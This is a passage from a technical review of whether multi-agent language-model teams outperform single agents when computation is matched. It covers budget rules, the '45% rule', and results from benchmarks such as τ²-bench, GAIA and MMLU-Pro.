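The inequality concerns how much information is available, not how much computation it takes to use it. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, but finding them can take an enormous amount of computation. A message that names the primes adds no information in the technical sense, but it makes that computation unnecessary.

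The inequality also applies to a single agent's reasoning, which is also derived from the question, yet models often answer better when they reason for longer. We therefore can't use the inequality to predict whether debate or voting makes better use of a given number of tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi treats that as a question for experiments.

The argument also assumes that no new evidence arrives. When an agent runs a test or searches the web, its message can contain information that was not in C. A single agent with the same tools could do the same, so this isn't necessarily an advantage of having a team. A fair comparison gives both systems the same tools.

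The least realistic assumption is that the model uses its context perfectly. Language models often overlook relevant details in long or noisy texts. The full context C still contains at least as much information as M, but C′, the part that the model effectively uses, may contain less than M. A good summary could then help. When Tran and Kiela corrupted most of the context, a team of agents working in sequence overtook the single agent, which gives this idea some support.

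Anchan and Sen model when it is better to hand work to an agent with a fresh context. In their example, an agent checks a ledger, and each transaction adds 400 tokens to its context. Its chance of an error rises from about 1% at the start to 5% at the 22nd transaction and 19% at the 100th. A new agent for every transaction would start from a 300-token summary instead, but each handoff has about a 2% risk of losing something important. With these made-up numbers, a handoff starts to prevent more errors than it causes at the 12th transaction. Those gains take until the 22nd transaction to offset the extra errors from earlier handoffs, so the multi-agent system does better only on ledgers of at least that length.

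They then tested the model on a real ledger task, giving both systems the same thinking budget per step. They measured how quickly the single agent's performance declined and how much each handoff hurt performance, and predicted that a team whose agents each handle five steps would outperform the single agent on tasks longer than about ten steps. The team did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. These results support the prediction for long tasks, but they don't confirm where the team first overtakes the single agent, because no task was shorter than 20 steps.

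A fresh context should help less as models get better at using long ones. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, express the trade-off as

gain from a message = context removed − β × relevant information lost

where β is larger for more capable models. A team that passes on its whole context can reproduce any single agent exactly, so under this theory the difference comes from what the messages leave out. In 18 comparisons on five benchmarks, teams did consistently better when the messages kept nearly all the relevant information, especially with weaker models. When the messages lost relevant information, the advantage shrank or reversed. But β stands for a model's general ability to cope with a long context and has no direct measurement, so the formula is better at explaining such results than at predicting them.

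### When a team could still win

In four situations, communication could help multiple agents outperform a single agent with the same budget. Each situation needs its own control, because it may also help agents that never communicate.

| Situation | Why a team could do better | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Split evidence | Agents have facts that the others lack | A vote among agents with the same partial evidence, and one agent with all of it |
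| Degraded context | A new agent reads a short summary instead of a long history | One agent that summarizes and clears its own history |
| External verification | A reliable check blocks harmful changes to an answer | Independent samples filtered by the same check |
| Different errors | Other models can catch a mistake | A vote among the same models without discussion, and the best single model at equal cost |

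Evidence split among several agents can determine an answer even when each piece is useless alone. Suppose three agents each hold a random digit, 0 or 1, and have to say whether the sum is odd. An agent that knows only one or two of the digits can do no better than guess, while one that knows all three can work out the answer. The agents still have to share their digits and add them correctly, so a gain from combining the evidence is possible but not guaranteed.

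The value of verification depends on how often discussion improves or spoils an answer. Suppose that in a round of discussion, agents correct 20% of their wrong answers and abandon 10% of their right ones. If they start at 80% accuracy, they gain four percentage points and lose eight, so accuracy falls to 76%. If a verifier accepts 90% of the corrections and 20% of the harmful changes, they gain 3.6 points and lose 1.6, so accuracy rises to 82%. A single agent might benefit just as much if the verifier chose among its samples, so the comparison needs a single-agent control with the same verifier.

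Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses a standard formula, K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ), for the effective number of independent agents among K agents with different errors, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Five agents count as about 1.7 independent agents if the correlation is 0.5, and about 2.8 if it is 0.2. The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for majority votes. It also applies to models that vote without talking to each other, so using several different models does not by itself justify having them debate.

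PACE's audit of nine studies found that no comparison included the controls for split evidence, verification or different errors. For degraded context, Anchan and Sen point to existing methods in which one agent compresses completed parts of its own history. A team that beats an ordinary single agent on a long task may not beat one that compresses its history.

### How the choice of resource changes the comparison

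The five-agent, three-round debate above can lead to very different baselines. The table assumes the same 800-token prompts and 200-token answers, and that output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens.

| Resource held equal | Samples the single agent may take |
|---|---|
| Number of agents | 5 |
| Model calls or written tokens | 15 |
| Money | About 19 |
| Total tokens | 23 |
| Waiting time | No fixed number, since samples can run in parallel |

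The ratios also differ in deployed systems. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), the multi-agent system made 1.70 times as many calls as the single agent and used 1.56 times as many input tokens and 1.90 times as many output tokens. It took 1.31 times as long and cost 2.02 times as much. If the price per input token and the price per output token had been the same for both systems, the cost ratio would lie between 1.56 and 1.90. Some of the multi-agent system's tokens must therefore have cost more, perhaps because fewer of them qualified for a discount on cached text.

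#### Thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela give the single agent the entire thinking budget in one call and divide the same budget among the team's workers. They don't count prompts or final answers, so the messages team members read from each other don't use any of the budget. Systems with equal thinking tokens can also make different numbers of calls. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) therefore treats the number of calls as a separate setting, and compares 6,000 thinking tokens in one call with 2,000 in each of three.

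A thinking budget is often an upper limit, and models may use much less. Google describes the budget setting for its Gemini models as a guide. Tran and Kiela requested 10,000 thinking tokens from a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Google's interface reported an average of 1,687 thinking tokens, and Tran and Kiela estimated that the visible reasoning came to about 359.

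They call the reported counts inflated because the counts are 4.7 times the visible amount, but this gap alone doesn't show that Google overcounts. According to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), providers including Google show users only a summary of the reasoning and bill for all of it. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) found that with some reasoning models, more than 90% of the tokens users pay for are hidden from them. *CoIn* (2025) points out that users also cannot verify the providers' counts.

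Tran and Kiela match the requested budget because it is the only quantity they can set directly. At the same 10,000-token request, the reported count for their debating team was 4,390 thinking tokens, 2.6 times the single agent's count. If these counts are roughly right, the team has the advantage of more thinking tokens. Under the PACE rule, a tie or a win for the single agent is then convincing, but a win for the team would be inconclusive.

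#### Completion tokens

Completion tokens are all the tokens a model writes, including hidden reasoning, tool calls and messages to other agents. In their customer-service study, Yang and Shi give single-agent and multi-agent systems the same budget of completion tokens, because total tokens would mostly count text that the models read repeatedly.

The single agent first runs without a limit. The team then gets four times the 75th percentile of the single agent's completion tokens per conversation. For GPT-5-nano on the airline tasks, that percentile was 51,297 tokens, so the team's limit was 205,188 per conversation. All the team's agents share this allowance. Each call reserves tokens before it starts, and the program then deducts what the call used. When the allowance runs low, the team receives a notice to finish before the cutoff.

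Such a ledger works only if it counts hidden reasoning, which made up 82% of the Gemini agent's output in one check. The costs recorded in that check were within 1% of the providers' bills.

Since the team may use several times as many tokens as a typical single-agent conversation, a loss for the team is strong evidence against it, unless the token limit caused the loss. The limit could well have done so, because 68% of the team's conversations ran out of tokens in one combination of model and domain. Yang and Shi therefore also ran the team without a limit in three settings.

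#### Iterations, money and time

A limit on iterations is easy to apply but controls computation only loosely. Kim and colleagues gave their systems the same maximum, but the centralized team took almost four times as many turns as the single agent. They also report a matched average of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. Yang and Shi found no description of a token limit that applied during each run, so individual runs could have differed widely. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its own comparison, where systems with shared step limits still differed in the number of calls they made and tokens they used.

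Money is a more practical measure than token count when the systems use different models, because a token from a large model usually costs more than one from a small model. Discounts for cached text also affect the cost, and ignoring them would have overstated the cost of Yang and Shi's Gemini agent by 42%.

Time can be matched by how long the user waits or by the total time of all the agents' calls. If three agents work in parallel for 10 seconds each, their calls add up to 30 seconds, but the user waits only 10. Matching the wait gives the team three times as much computing time as a single agent, while matching the total gives both the same amount. Speed may be the best reason to use a team on work that divides well, but none of the nine studies in PACE's audit controlled for time, so they can't show whether teams reach a given accuracy sooner.

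## What budget-matched comparisons have found

Du and colleagues reported gains from debate in 2023, and Li and colleagues reported gains from adding more "agents" in 2024. These early comparisons strongly favored teams, but neither separated the effect of communication from that of extra computation, as explained earlier.

Experiments by Choi and colleagues in 2025 separate the effect of debate from that of majority voting. Five agents first answered each question alone and then debated it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averaged the results over 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single agent scored 67.0%, the debate 71.5%, and a majority vote on the five initial answers 74.7%. Debate therefore scored 4.5 points higher than a single agent but about three points lower than voting without debate.

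### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's 2025 article *How we built our multi-agent research system* argued for using teams of agents for open-ended web research. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 plans the work and starts several subagents running Claude Sonnet 4, which search for different things at the same time. Anthropic reported that this team outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal set of research tasks. When asked to find the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500, the team divided up the search and succeeded, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

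The 90.2% is a relative gain on private tasks, so nobody else can repeat the comparison. Anthropic put the multi-agent system's token use at about 15 times that of an ordinary chat and a single agent's at about four times, so the multi-agent system used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Tran and Kiela note that Anthropic attributes much of the advantage to this extra computation. The system may well be worth its price for broad searches, but the result doesn't show that several agents use a given number of tokens better than one does.

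### Large gains and large losses on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing the five designs described earlier with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. The latest version of their paper covers 260 configurations, up from 180 in earlier versions. The table shows success rates averaged over the models, with the change relative to the single agent in brackets.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
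|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (analysts' questions) | 34.9% | Centralized, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent, about 55% (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralized, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent, about 21% (−35%) |
| Workbench (office tools) | 62.9% | Decentralized, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent, about 56% (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralized, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
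| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

The two extremes fit the earlier explanation, since financial research, unlike crafting, divides into parallel jobs. The average over all benchmarks and designs hides these extremes, with teams performing only 0.3% worse than single agents.

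Even on Finance-Agent, much of the gain didn't require communication between agents. The independent team, whose agents exchange no messages, gained about 20 percentage points, compared with 28 for the centralized team. Joining the outputs of several separate attempts by one agent might therefore have achieved much of the improvement.

The budget rule also makes the teams' losses more convincing than their gains. Iteration limits were only loosely matched, and the paper's appendix lists 10 iterations for a single agent, 27 in total for the decentralized team and up to 45 for the centralized team's three workers. The extra turns may explain part of the teams' improvement on Finance-Agent, but they can't explain why teams did so much worse on PlanCraft.

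### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb: adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The rule comes from a regression, an equation fitted to the results that predicts a system's success rate from properties of the model, the task and the team. In this equation, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

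where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero when P is 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. The exact figure deserves little weight. Single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks on average, so a point above the average should be slightly higher than that. The 0.040 is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, and the location of the threshold depends on it.

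Kim and colleagues checked the rule on eight models using SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, with 20 tasks for each of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. In 15 combinations, the rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent. The exception was GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, where the single agent solved 65% and the best team 70%, a difference of one task. The regression had already used data from both benchmarks, so this was not an independent test.

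Picking the best of four teams makes a gain more likely, so a stricter check uses the published scores for the centralized team alone. In the nine combinations where the single agent scored below 45%, this team did better in five, equally well in two and worse in two. In the seven where the single agent scored 45% or more, the team did worse every time. The scores are therefore stronger evidence against using teams where a single agent does well than for using them where it does poorly.

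Yang and Shi point out a statistical problem that weakens even the warning. Chance alone produces apparent losses for teams when the single agent's score is high and apparent gains when it is low. Suppose a single agent and a team would both succeed on half of all such tasks. If the single agent happens to solve 12 of 20, its measured success rate is 60%, and the team appears to lose ten points. If the single agent happens to solve only eight, the team appears to gain ten.

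The regression fits only moderately well. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations held back from the fitting. A much simpler version, with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360. The full equation correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, but it did worse with newer models. On BrowseComp-Plus, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would do best for all three models tested: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash.

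The interaction between adding agents and single-agent success is statistically significant (p = 0.004) if all 260 configurations are treated as independent. But they come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark tend to be similar. A cluster-robust test, which accounts for this similarity, gives p = 0.105. The single agent's success rate alone remains a significant predictor, but this mainly shows that all systems do better where single agents do better.

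In the 2026 *Nature Machine Intelligence* version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. That is fair, because a high single-agent score is a reason to demand good evidence before building a team, but a low score is a poor reason to expect a team to help.

### Multi-hop questions with equal thinking budgets

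Tran and Kiela tested single agents and teams on FRAMES and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. They used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. In their main team, a planner breaks the question into steps, workers complete the steps in order, and an aggregator writes the answer. In the other four teams, agents work on subtasks in parallel, take different roles, debate, or answer separately and let a judge choose.

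The single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every thinking budget except the smallest. The table shows averages over the four models and two question sets for the two smallest budgets.

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |

With 100 tokens, no system could produce much useful reasoning. The teams may have done better because the limit didn't cover their written answers, which gave them extra room to work through the question.

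The results in Tran and Kiela's paper are closer to a tie than to a single-agent win, although its title says that single agents "outperform" teams. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's reading of 96 comparisons from the paper, teams averaged 0.7 points below the single agent and scored higher in 32. Without the sequential team, which resembles one agent reasoning in stages, the other teams averaged 0.2 points above the single agent. Tran and Kiela also used a lenient test for ties, counting two systems as tied if their 95% confidence intervals overlap, which can happen even when the difference between them is statistically significant.

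Teams got some of their best results with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 500 thinking tokens on FRAMES, the sequential team and the debate both scored 66.0%, while the single agent scored 60.0%. Such leads are inconclusive because of Gemini's loose budget control, described earlier. Tran and Kiela also asked the single agent to list ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, this version consistently beat the ordinary single agent. But on FRAMES with 500 thinking tokens, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 60.0% to 45.0%, so asking for longer reasoning isn't a reliable substitute for a team.

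### Customer service on τ²-bench

In October 2026, Yang and Shi tested whether the 45% rule holds when an agent serves a customer. In their centralized team, an orchestrator talks to the customer and plans the work, a database agent makes all the tool calls, and an advisor interprets the company's policy. All three use the same model as the single agent. Each system attempted 50 tasks in each domain, three times each, and the team worked under the token limit described earlier. The table shows the single agent's success rate followed by the team's.

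| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 42.7% → 45.3% | 68.0% → 44.7% | 32.7% → 19.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.7% → 58.0% | 76.0% → 48.0% | 77.3% → 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.7% → 62.7% | 77.3% → 41.3% | 34.0% → 12.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7% → 55.3% | 80.0% → 25.3% | 91.3% → 10.7% |

Teams scored a weighted average of 28 points lower than single agents, with a 95% interval from 12 to 44 points. Only GPT-5-nano's airline team did not do worse, and its small lead could be due to chance. The 45% rule predicts that a team will do better when the single agent is clearly below the threshold. GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were clearly below it on telecom tasks, but their teams scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agents.

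Yang and Shi could not establish whether stronger models lose more from working in a team. To avoid the statistical problem described above, they measured each model's ability by its success in the other two domains. The estimated slope was −0.41, but its interval ran from −1.51 to 0.68, which is compatible with a steep decline or none. The test still contradicts the gains that the rule predicts for weak agents.

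A flaw in the team may account for some of its losses. The orchestrator had to tell the database agent which changes to make, but it never saw the tools' schemas, which list each tool's name and the inputs it accepts. As a result, the database agent carried out only 25% of 2,744 orders exactly as written. The system corrected the 13% that named a nonexistent tool and the 19% that used the wrong input names, and it refused or diverted another 41%. Yang and Shi later gave the orchestrator the schemas in a small trial, and the share of orders carried out as written rose to 72% (13 of 18). They did not repeat the full experiment.

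The token limit also hurt the team, but it cannot explain all the losses. On telecom tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, 68% of the team's conversations reached the limit, and none of those succeeded. Even if all of them had succeeded, the team would have scored about 79%, well below the single agent's 91.3%. Yang and Shi also removed the limit for the three combinations where the single agent scored lowest. At best, the team then matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

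Yang and Shi found that the team's separate planner and policy advisor did not measurably reduce wrong changes to the database, although preventing those errors is one reason to use such a team. Their results are strong evidence against this team, but a team whose planner has information about its tools might do considerably better.

### PACE's audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results from nine published studies to see how much the choice of baseline matters. In the 474 comparisons with a sampled or resource-matched baseline, multi-agent teams scored 4.2 percentage points below the baseline on average and failed to beat it 74% of the time.

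Five of the studies tested the same teams against both a single answer and a vote over several samples. Teams beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the vote matched or beat the team. Most of those 53 wins over the single answer were weak, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi estimates that only 15 were too large to explain by chance.

Some of the teams' gains over stronger baselines are probably real. Teams were significantly ahead in 35 of the 474 comparisons and significantly behind in 171. If teams and baselines were equally good, chance would produce only about 12 significant results in each direction. These counts are rough because many comparisons share a baseline.

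Six of the nine studies behind the average loss of 4.2 points are sceptical audits of teams, so the average does not represent multi-agent research as a whole. It includes only 18 comparisons from Kim and colleagues, all on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which leaves out the large gains on Finance-Agent. It also draws on some evidence discussed separately in this report, including Tran and Kiela's results, so it does not independently confirm that evidence.

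Results can depend as much on who runs the comparison as on the baseline. One method beat its baselines by 8.9 points in the paper that introduced it, but trailed by 2.4 points in a later audit. The two papers may have used different tasks and baselines, so this doesn't prove that the first result was wrong. Wunderlich and colleagues' study, the only one in the collection with a positive average, contributes two configurations. Their two-point lead was read from plots of accuracy against cost, without matching the computation on each question.

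### Debate at measured token cost

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran new experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. Five copies debated 250 MMLU-Pro questions for three rounds and answered 56.7% correctly, using an average of 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 independent samples answered 58.1% correctly, using an average of 13,982. The 95% interval for debate's accuracy minus the vote's is −6.5 to +3.5 points, which rules out a large advantage for debate but not a small one.

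Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested whether the content of the messages mattered by replacing each one with text from a different question. Accuracy was then 55.0%, so relevant messages added less than two points. Debate also made agents agree on wrong answers more often. All five gave the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. A mixture-of-agents system, in which models read and combine earlier answers, scored 7.2 points below a vote with the same budget.

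A second experiment tested debate on a task that required communication. In 200 hidden-profile problems, five agents chose among four candidates. All five saw the same four criteria, which favored the wrong candidate. Six other criteria together pointed to the right candidate, but each agent saw only two of them. The table compares debate with several controls.

| System | Correct | Tokens per problem |
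|---|---|---|
| Debate with split evidence | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Vote among the five agents | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote over 30 samples with split evidence | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate with irrelevant messages | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |

Debate scored far higher than a vote that used almost the same number of tokens. This is not clear evidence that communication helped, because random guessing would get 25% right, and debate with irrelevant messages also scored higher than the vote, although it used more tokens.

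The agents failed mainly because they didn't share their information. All five disclosed all their private criteria in only 6% of the problems. In exploratory runs, about 79% of the initial answers named the wrong candidate, and agreement made this error hard to correct. When an agent and its four peers all chose that candidate, the agent changed its answer only 4.4% of the time, compared with 63% when the messages were irrelevant. Irrelevant text may have helped simply because it didn't reinforce the mistake.

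These results come from a small model and may not apply to stronger ones. A DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters also failed in a trial of 50 problems, scoring 0% when the evidence was split among agents and 100% when one agent had all of it. Most of its text was private reasoning that the other agents could not read.

Two other ways a team might gain an advantage remain unproven. Combining Llama with a Qwen model made the agents' errors less similar but improved the vote by only 0.3 points. On 80 programming problems where the evidence was split among agents and the code was checked, the success rate was 8.7 points higher with relevant messages than with irrelevant ones, but the interval of −1.3 to +18.8 includes zero.

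### Equal call budgets and shared step limits

*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team made up of a planner, an executor that acts and a critic that suggests corrections. Every role used the same seven-billion-parameter model. A program repeatedly rewrote the prompts to improve performance, and the single agent and the team had the same total number of model calls.

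On 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, the multi-agent team succeeded on 76.9% and the single agent on 75.4%. The team solved nine tasks that the single agent failed, and failed seven that the single agent solved. The difference could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a four-point loss to a seven-point gain for the team. The team also made 1.8 times as many calls per task during the test. On WebShop, a simulated shop that gives partial credit, the team scored 0.185 and the single agent 0.245, which was also not a significant difference.

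The program wrote useful instructions for the executor but left the planner's and critic's prompts empty. Each attempt with the multi-agent team took more calls, so the program could try fewer prompts within the fixed budget. When Dylan and colleagues removed this disadvantage by giving the multi-agent team two to three times as many calls, both systems scored 73.9%.

*Do More Agents Help?* covers more designs but controls computation less tightly. It compares one agent with six teams, all using GPT-4.1, on 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks, mostly static questions in mathematics, reasoning and coding. Each system ran every task three times. The single agent averaged 76.7%, and five of the teams scored between 1.7 and 8.8 points lower. The sixth, EvoAgent, which rewrites its agents' prompts, scored 79.7% and beat the single agent in every run.

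EvoAgent's lead does not show that it makes better use of tokens, because it used 1.27 times as many as the single agent. Nearly two-thirds of the lead also came from BBH, a set of reasoning problems, on which it scored 94.6% and the single agent 78.3%. Other teams had similarly uneven results:

- Debate raised accuracy on HumanEval from 85.0% to 94.7%, but lowered it on the AIME mathematics competition from 48.9% to 27.8%.
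- ChatEval, in which agents with different roles discuss an answer, raised accuracy on the instruction-following test IFEval from 63.1% to 85.3%. It scored only 4.4% on AIME and used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent overall.

Discussion between agents can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In records of 371 grade-school mathematics problems from one ChatEval run, the final answer was wrong in 36 cases where the first agent had been right, and right in only six where the first agent had been wrong.

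The best result for teams in this study came on GAIA. Jarvis, which plans a task and then assigns its parts to executors, answered 77 of 165 questions correctly, compared with 62 for the single agent, and used about 28% fewer tokens. This result passes PACE's test for a gain over a particular baseline. But it comes from one run, and Jarvis was the best of six teams, so part of its nine-point lead may be luck. EvoAgent, which won on the other benchmarks, scored slightly below the single agent. The single agent could also delegate searches to a helper, which makes the contrast between one agent and several less clear.

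An earlier version of *Do More Agents Help?* reports an even higher GAIA score of about 67% for a workflow modelled on Claude Code, which creates agents as it needs them. That workflow ran in separate software with its own tools, so the score reflects the whole system and doesn't show how much having several agents contributed.

### Teams designed by a program or an expert

Some systems design a new team for each task or search for a good design in advance. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six such systems with a vote over five samples from a single agent. The comparison used GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro on hard science and mathematics questions, repository repair and web research.

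A vote among a model's samples usually scored higher than a team, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The team's cost includes the computation used to find its design. A vote among GPT-5 samples also reliably beat the most elaborate GPT-4o teams with less than half the tokens, so using a better model helped more than using a more complicated system. The main exception was the mathematics portion of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Teams of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro scored substantially higher there, but they could cost about ten times as much, so a vote with the same budget might have matched them.

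Jwalapuram and colleagues then created 588 problems that should suit teams. Each gives 30 days of share prices for several companies and a list of investors' transactions. The task is to identify the investor who could have reached a given profit or loss first or last. Separate agents can work out the timing for different investors, but the automatically designed teams again failed to match the vote's balance of accuracy and cost.

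A team designed by experts did much better. One agent identifies the problem's structure, others find the relevant prices, and others calculate using only those prices. A Python program runs these steps in parallel for each investor and compares the final dates. This team balanced accuracy and cost better than the other systems with every model shown except GPT-4o. The comparison excluded Gemini 2.5 Pro because the automatically designed teams were too expensive to run with it.

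The expert team shows that a well-designed division of work can be useful, but its success didn't come from communication alone, because its designers knew the structure of the task and fixed code handled the coordination and the final comparison. A single agent that had the same Python program and could clear its context between investors would be a fairer control than five attempts to solve the whole problem at once.

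### Results by type of task

The table combines these results with two comparisons described earlier, Anchan and Sen's ledger experiment and Chen and colleagues' MAC-Bench. Percentages with a plus or minus sign are changes relative to the single agent's score, and points are percentage points.

| Type of task | Comparison | Budget rule | Result for teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | Kim and colleagues | Iterations, loosely matched | +57% to +81% |
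| Crafting with strictly ordered steps | Kim and colleagues | Iterations, loosely matched | −39% to −70% |
| Web research and office tools | Kim and colleagues | Iterations, loosely matched | −35% to +9% |
| Repository repair and command-line work | Kim and colleagues | Iterations, loosely matched | −19% to +2% |
| Multi-hop questions | Tran and Kiela | Requested thinking tokens | About level, except at the smallest budget |
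| Customer service | Yang and Shi | Completion tokens, with up to four times as many for the team | 28 points lower, with a flawed planner |
| Multiple-choice questions with shared evidence | Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | Total tokens | Debate 1.5 points lower, not significant |
| Choices with split evidence | Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | Total tokens, nearly equal | Debate 17 points above a vote, but below chance |
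| Household tasks | Dylan and colleagues | Model calls while improving prompts | 1.5 points higher, not significant |
| Ten mostly static benchmarks | *Do More Agents Help?* | Shared step limits | One of six teams ahead, by three points |
| GAIA | *Do More Agents Help?* | Shared step limits | Best of six teams nine points ahead, in one run |
| Very hard mathematics | Jwalapuram and colleagues | Costs measured but unequal | Ahead with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
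| Share-price problems | Jwalapuram and colleagues | Costs measured but unequal | Expert's team did well, automatic designs did not |
| Long ledgers | Anchan and Sen | Thinking tokens per step | Ahead at 20, 50 and 100 steps |
| Interdependent office and software work | Chen and colleagues | Same token limit per task | One team about level, three behind |
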